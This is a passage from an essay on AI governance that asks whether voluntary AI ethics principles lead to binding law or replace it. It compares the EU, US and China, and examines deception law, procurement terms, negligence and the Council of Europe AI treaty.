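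Ethics washing can only replace law if it makes people want law less. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Even modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The experiments measured opinions about environmental rules, not votes on AI bills, but they make it plausible that voluntary AI principles take the place of law.

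Those who prefer soft law do not see a principle that stays voluntary as a failure. Marchant holds a mild version of this view. He calls soft law "second best" but often the only option at first, and he expects some of it to harden gradually into binding law. Adam Thierer goes much further in a 2022 post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation. He argues that algorithmic systems change too quickly for statutes and that requiring permission in advance prevents useful experiments. He also thinks critics underrate existing law. American agencies can already recall unsafe cars, medicines and consumer products, and injured people can sue.

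Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that most writing on the subject wrongly assumes states want roughly the same thing. When powerful states disagree about who should gain, they use soft law to weaken hard law made elsewhere, and hard law to override soft law. One of the paper's examples is the Codex Alimentarius, an international body that writes voluntary food standards. In 1995 new trade rules gave these standards legal weight in World Trade Organization disputes. That July the body approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, despite European opposition. The standards were still voluntary, but states fought over them much harder once they had legal consequences.

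Each view implies something different about when laws should appear and what they should contain.

| View | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | A binding rule follows the principle within some years | The law repeats the principle in more exact words |
| Substitute | Companies make promises when a bill threatens, and the bill then stalls | The promise covers the same subject but leaves out outside checks |
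| Better tool | Law comes late or not at all, and soon needs revision | Guidance keeps up with the technology while law deals with proven harms |
| Rivals | Governments answer one another's rules with rules of their own | Two texts on one subject conflict |

### What happened in the three jurisdictions

The EU best fits the view that voluntary principles are a first draft of law. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after its expert group published the ethics guidelines, and six of the guidelines' seven requirements became at least partly binding. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the guidelines "ethics washing" the month they appeared, which turned out to be too pessimistic. The Commission's April 2018 strategy, which came before the group, mentioned a legal framework but proposed no new rules, as Marchant notes, so the guidelines preceded a firm plan to legislate.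 Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation three months after the guidelines appeared, which may better explain why a law followed, but the guidelines shaped what it required.

Voluntary codes also took the place of law in parts of the EU's approach. The AI Act left the requirement on societal and environmental well-being mostly to such codes. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried but failed to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct.

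In the United States, the answer depends on the level of government. California's SB 53 wrote much of what companies had promised in 2023 and 2024 into law, as the first-draft view predicts. Congress has not enacted those promises in more than three years. The companies' September 2026 accord with President Trump looks more like a substitute for law. They signed it while a bill requiring yearly audits was before Congress, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The timing is only suggestive, because Senate talks on a separate safety bill had already stalled and the audit bill's House sponsor kept working on it after the accord.

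Shaffer and Pollack wrote about conflicts between countries, but the rivalry they describe between soft and hard law also appears in Washington's dealings with the states. The Trump administration offers developers a voluntary federal framework while asking courts and Congress to set aside binding state laws.

China's main AI rules did not begin as ethical principles, so the view that principles are a first draft of law explains little about them. That view does fit the 2026 rule on ethics reviews, whose criteria closely follow what government experts wrote in 2019 and 2021. China also sometimes writes the binding rule first. The regulator's rule on generative AI came six months before the formally voluntary test for applying it.

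Of the three cases, China's is the hardest to reconcile with the better-tool view. Its regulator drafts and replaces binding rules about as fast as other governments revise guidelines, so hard law need not be slow. It can do this partly because companies and citizens have few ways to challenge the rules, a trade-off Thierer would certainly reject. The EU's record fits the view better, because the high-risk duties were late and needed amending before they applied. Still, nobody has had to rewrite the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, which suggests that speed matters less for simple norms.

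### Can one tell in advance?

The Yale philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, tries to separate the two kinds of soft law while negotiators are still drafting it. He calls soft law iterative if it moves toward a binding text and substitutive if it takes the place of one. He looks for four signs:

- The text has an expiry date or a review mechanism.
- It announces a binding successor with a timeline.
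- It gives specific tasks to identifiable actors.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

He considers a text with none of these almost certainly substitutive. He thinks most prominent international texts are mainly substitutive, including UNESCO's Recommendation and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The OECD Principles are arguably an exception. His title refers to the boy who cried wolf because he thinks each new declaration without enforcement makes people take the next one less seriously. Worse, people may believe somebody is protecting them and stop asking for binding rules.

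The four signs do not predict the record very well. Floridi, who helped to write the EU's 2019 guidelines as a member of the expert group, counts them as iterative. They came with a pilot and a revision, but they announced no binding successor, required no reporting and addressed everyone who works with AI. UNESCO's Recommendation does at least as well on the four signs, since member states are expected to report on their progress. The more useful difference is that the Commission could propose a law and UNESCO could not. The signs may still help to compare texts from the same issuer.

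### Four ways to bind without a new statute

A principle can have legal force even if no legislature enacts it. Most examples come from the United States, which has no general AI statute but does have active regulators, large government contracts and frequent lawsuits.

Under deception law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a public promise, and Marchant suggested in 2019 that it could enforce AI codes this way. The FTC soon took similar action against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched the feature on. For most users it was on by default, and the company used some of their images to develop face recognition for business customers. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made Everalbum delete the models it had built from users' photos. The company paid no fine, because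 the FTC usually cannot impose one for a first deception of this kind.

The promise has to be specific enough for a regulator to check. A regulator can check "We will not scan your face without permission," but probably not "We aim to develop AI responsibly."

A government can write a principle into its purchasing contracts. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". New contracts must include both, and a supplier that loses its contract for a breach may also have to pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

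The 2025 executive order on federal AI purchasing treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, while the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights asked developers to design against discrimination. Purchasing terms make principles binding quickly, but only the principles the current government prefers.

A statute can give companies a legal defence for following a voluntary text. Under the Texas act, a company that discovers a violation through its own review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework or a comparable one. The framework is still voluntary, but ignoring it becomes riskier.

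Colorado's 2024 act contained a similar defence, but its replacement dropped it. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), many companies will probably follow such frameworks anyway, because the new act's rules on sharing liability for discrimination give developers and deployers a reason to keep proof that they were careful. That seems likely for large companies with legal departments, but less likely for small landlords.

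In a negligence case, a court can use voluntary guidelines as evidence of what a careful person would have done. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of his leg after hospital staff failed to deal with a cast that was cutting off his circulation. The hospital argued that it only had to match the usual practice of hospitals in the area. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury also consider accreditation standards written for hospitals in general, as evidence but not as proof of negligence.

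Broad principles are harder for courts to apply than technical standards. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030, relying partly on the United Nations' non-binding principles on business and human rights. It held that these mattered whether or not Shell had signed up to them. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit emissions but could not derive a particular percentage for one company. A court applying "fairness" to a hiring program might have the same trouble deriving a specific requirement. No published judgment appears to have used AI principles this way so far.

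### The Council of Europe's treaty

Treaties are the usual way to make an international principle binding on states. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the Council's summary, the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan, took part in drafting it alongside the Council's members.

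The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024, Treaty Series No. 225) turns familiar principles into duties for governments. Each party must "adopt or maintain measures" on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and other matters. It must also provide remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, and report on its progress within two years of joining.

These duties are much looser than a statute's. For chatbots, each party "shall seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context", people know they are dealing with an AI system. Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives providers far less discretion.

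The treaty does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Parties must address the risks that private companies create, but each may either apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act, so its commitment is subject to the Act's postponed dates.

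In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the drafts, Stoyanova (2025) finds that negotiators lowered the level of protection as they went along. They also settled on a framework convention, a looser kind of treaty that sets broad principles and leaves states to carry them out. The preparatory study had given three reasons for that form: detailed duties might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Governments give nearly the same reasons for preferring soft law. The treaty is high in obligation but low in precision and delegation. No court hears disputes between the parties, who must settle them by negotiation or other peaceful means.

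Stoyanova thinks abstract duties need not be weak, since parties must also respect existing human rights law. She expects the convention's principles to help courts interpret that law. The European Court of Human Rights already consults other treaties when it decides cases, so the convention could influence its judgments as voluntary guidelines can influence a negligence case.

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified on 15 May, after the European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*.

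The EU's ratification counts toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 member states has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three must come from the fifteen other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. American ratification looks unlikely under Trump.

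If four more signatories had ratified the AI treaty in December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027, because the text requires a wait of at least three months. That would be 31 months after it opened for signature. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which needed the same number of ratifications, also took 31 months, from November 2001 to July 2004, so the AI treaty is not unusually slow yet. It is now at the third of the five stages, enacted but not in force.

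### How much do these routes add to the count?

Schwab and colleagues found that 22% of provisions on general-purpose AI are in binding law, but this figure leaves out promises that become enforceable through deception law, contracts or negligence. Including them would raise it, though probably not by much. In the Zurich team's collection of 84 guidelines, 19 came from companies. If all 19 contained an enforceable promise, deception law would make those guidelines, 23% of the collection, binding on the companies that wrote them. The real share must be far lower, because company principles mostly state aims, whereas Everalbum got into trouble over a specific claim about one feature.

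It makes more sense to count these principles separately, as binding on some people under some conditions.

| Route | Whom it binds | What it misses | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | Companies that made a specific public promise | Companies that promised nothing | The company withdraws the promise |
| Purchasing terms | Suppliers to that government | Everyone without a contract | A new government changes the terms |
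| Legal defence | Nobody, though it rewards those who follow the framework | Companies willing to risk a penalty | The legislature removes it, as Colorado did |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Anyone a victim can sue for negligence | Harms that victims never discover | The guideline changes |
| Council of Europe treaty | States that ratify, once it is in force | Defence, and most national security uses | A state leaves on about three months' notice |

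As a result, people are protected unevenly. Suppose a software company falsely tells employers that its hiring tool is unbiased. The FTC could act on behalf of the employers who bought the tool. But a woman whom the tool wrongly rejected was not a customer, and the FTC Act gives her no right to sue, so she would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

Deception law also exposes companies to more risk the more they promise. A developer that publishes a detailed testing plan can face a claim if it skips a test, a risk that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. Lawyers therefore have a reason to advise clients to keep their principles vague. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models, because a developer that refuses to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did, still has to meet the Act's requirements.

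Companies can also withdraw their promises. Google's 2018 principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Deception law could still apply to a breach that happened while the pledge was in place, but it did not require Google to keep the pledge or to justify dropping it.

Regulators can change their minds too, which weakens Thierer's argument that existing law is an adequate backstop. In December 2025 the FTC cited Trump's AI Action Plan when it set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. California's SB 53 offers somewhat better protection against companies changing their minds. A large developer may rewrite its safety framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and follow the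 new version.
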